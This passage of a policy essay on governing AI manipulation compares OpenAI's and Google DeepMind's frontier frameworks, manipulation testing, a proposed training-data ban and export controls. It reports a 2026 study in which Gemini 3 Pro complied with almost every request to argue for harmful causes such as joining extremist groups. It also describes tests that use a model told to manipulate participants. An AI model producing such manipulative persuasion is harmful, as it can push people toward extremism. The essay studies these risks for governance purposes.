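The difficulty is deciding what level of persuasive ability is too high, and the leading developers have made different choices. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the company's main process for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It said it would address persuasion through its instructions for model behavior, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

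Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that makes tools against manipulated media, told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called OpenAI's reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". An unnamed safety researcher at another organisation defended the change to Fortune, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release.

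The EU code has since brought the subject back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet the code, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and weapons such as biological ones. The framework sets out tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company expects monitoring for manipulation after release to work better than testing beforehand.

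That is a reasonable position on influence operations, because an operation is a pattern of use across many accounts and testing the model alone can't reveal it. The monitoring has had some success. gnidaproject reports in *Disinformation update* that OpenAI exposed a network that was using its models and connected it to Rybar, a Russian media company under British sanctions. But OpenAI can monitor only operators who use its servers, and the Moscow centre had its own server.

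In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the capabilities that trigger special precautions. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, making severe harm more likely. The company would then have to write a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) and get internal approval before releasing the model to the public.

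Google DeepMind (2026) tests for this by randomly assigning people to a model told to manipulate them, a model not told to do so, or material without AI, and then measuring their attitudes and behaviour. But the threshold isn't numerical, and the company calls it exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for a model that reaches the threshold, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. The company can also take into account that a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, so one careless company could lower the standard for others. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

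A formal threshold is also a poor guide to how a model behaves. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for harmful positions, such as joining extremist groups. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always refused. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, although Google had a threshold for manipulation and OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its main framework. The test did not measure whether the models' arguments were persuasive, and Google has since released newer models. Still, the results suggest that regulators would learn more from testing whether a model refuses such requests than from reading its developer's framework.

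### Keeping human weaknesses out of training

In *Here’s How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Martin Skladany proposes acting even earlier, by forbidding developers to train models on research in behavioural economics and neuroscience. The ban would cover findings on how people respond to the framing of a choice, fear losses and follow a crowd. Developers would document what they had removed and give inspectors random samples of their training data. Governments would try to extract the forbidden knowledge from models, and pay outside hackers who succeeded. Specialised medical, public health and educational systems could get exemptions.

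Skladany argues that removing data before training is easier than preventing every harmful answer afterwards, since users keep finding ways around safeguards. Skladany expects AI companies to object that making existing models unlearn this material is nearly impossible, and replies that retraining takes a lot of resources but can be done. Skladany concedes that a model might still learn human weaknesses from the way people communicate, but doesn't think this is a reason to do nothing.

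The concession is more damaging than Skladany allows. Novels, advertisements and political speeches are full of persuasion, and no developer could remove it all. In the largest experiments, models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. The small open-weight model improved by learning from scored conversations, not from psychology papers. The ban would therefore leave the most effective known methods in place. It would also make general models worse at helping psychologists, doctors and people who want to recognise manipulation. Someone could test the idea by training two small models, one with the research and one without, and comparing how well they persuade.

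### Comparing the options

The scores below are judgements. "Definition" means how easily officials could tell what a rule covers, and a low cost to research is good.

| Option | Definition | Reach abroad | Cost to research | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List-based control | Poor, since sellers can split up a system | Fair, but hosted access often escapes | High, or moderate with good exemptions | None for persuasion, and some refused sales for spyware |
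| Catch-all control | Good, but officials must prove knowledge | Fair, since it follows Americans anywhere | Low | None for persuasion |
| Sanctions | Good, since a name is enough | Fair, but weak against state-funded firms | Low | Weak, since sites closed and replacements appeared |
| Political advertising rules | Good for paid advertisements | Poor outside the EU | Low | Fair, since advertising fell despite many breaches |
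| Platform rules on concealed accounts | Fair | Good, wherever the platform operates | Low, except for covert experiments | Weak, since large networks still operate |
| Developer duties | Poor, since nobody has agreed a threshold | Fair, but not for downloaded models | Low to moderate, since refusals can block experiments | Fair for refusals, unknown for influence campaigns |
| Ban on training data | Poor | Poor without a treaty | High | None |

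The list-based control does badly here, but there is a good case for keeping a narrow one because it would create a record of the trade. A company would have to apply before each sale of listed campaign software, even if nobody suspected the buyer. Under a catch-all control, officials hear about a sale only if the exporter has doubts or the officials already know something about the customer, and sanctions usually come after a campaign has started. Nobody knows how many companies sell covert influence systems or to whom, so even a few dozen applications a year would be useful.

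With a list of controlled tools, a company can also check whether its product is covered before it signs a contract. Without that list, its lawyers have to judge whether a foreign client's plans amount to election interference, and a blacklist of buyers helps them only if a government has already named the client.

Prosecutors would benefit too, because they would have to show that the company knowingly sent listed software abroad without a licence, but not what the ministry meant to do with it, which may be recorded only in a foreign capital. Koren and Spicher found that six of the seven US export enforcement actions in the first half of 2026 concerned violations of the Entity List, which suggests that clear lists make enforcement easier. But the Entity List names buyers, so the finding supports naming companies at least as much as listing tools.

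All of these advantages disappear if the law doesn't treat hosted access as an export, because a company could then sell logins without leaving a licensing record or committing an offence.
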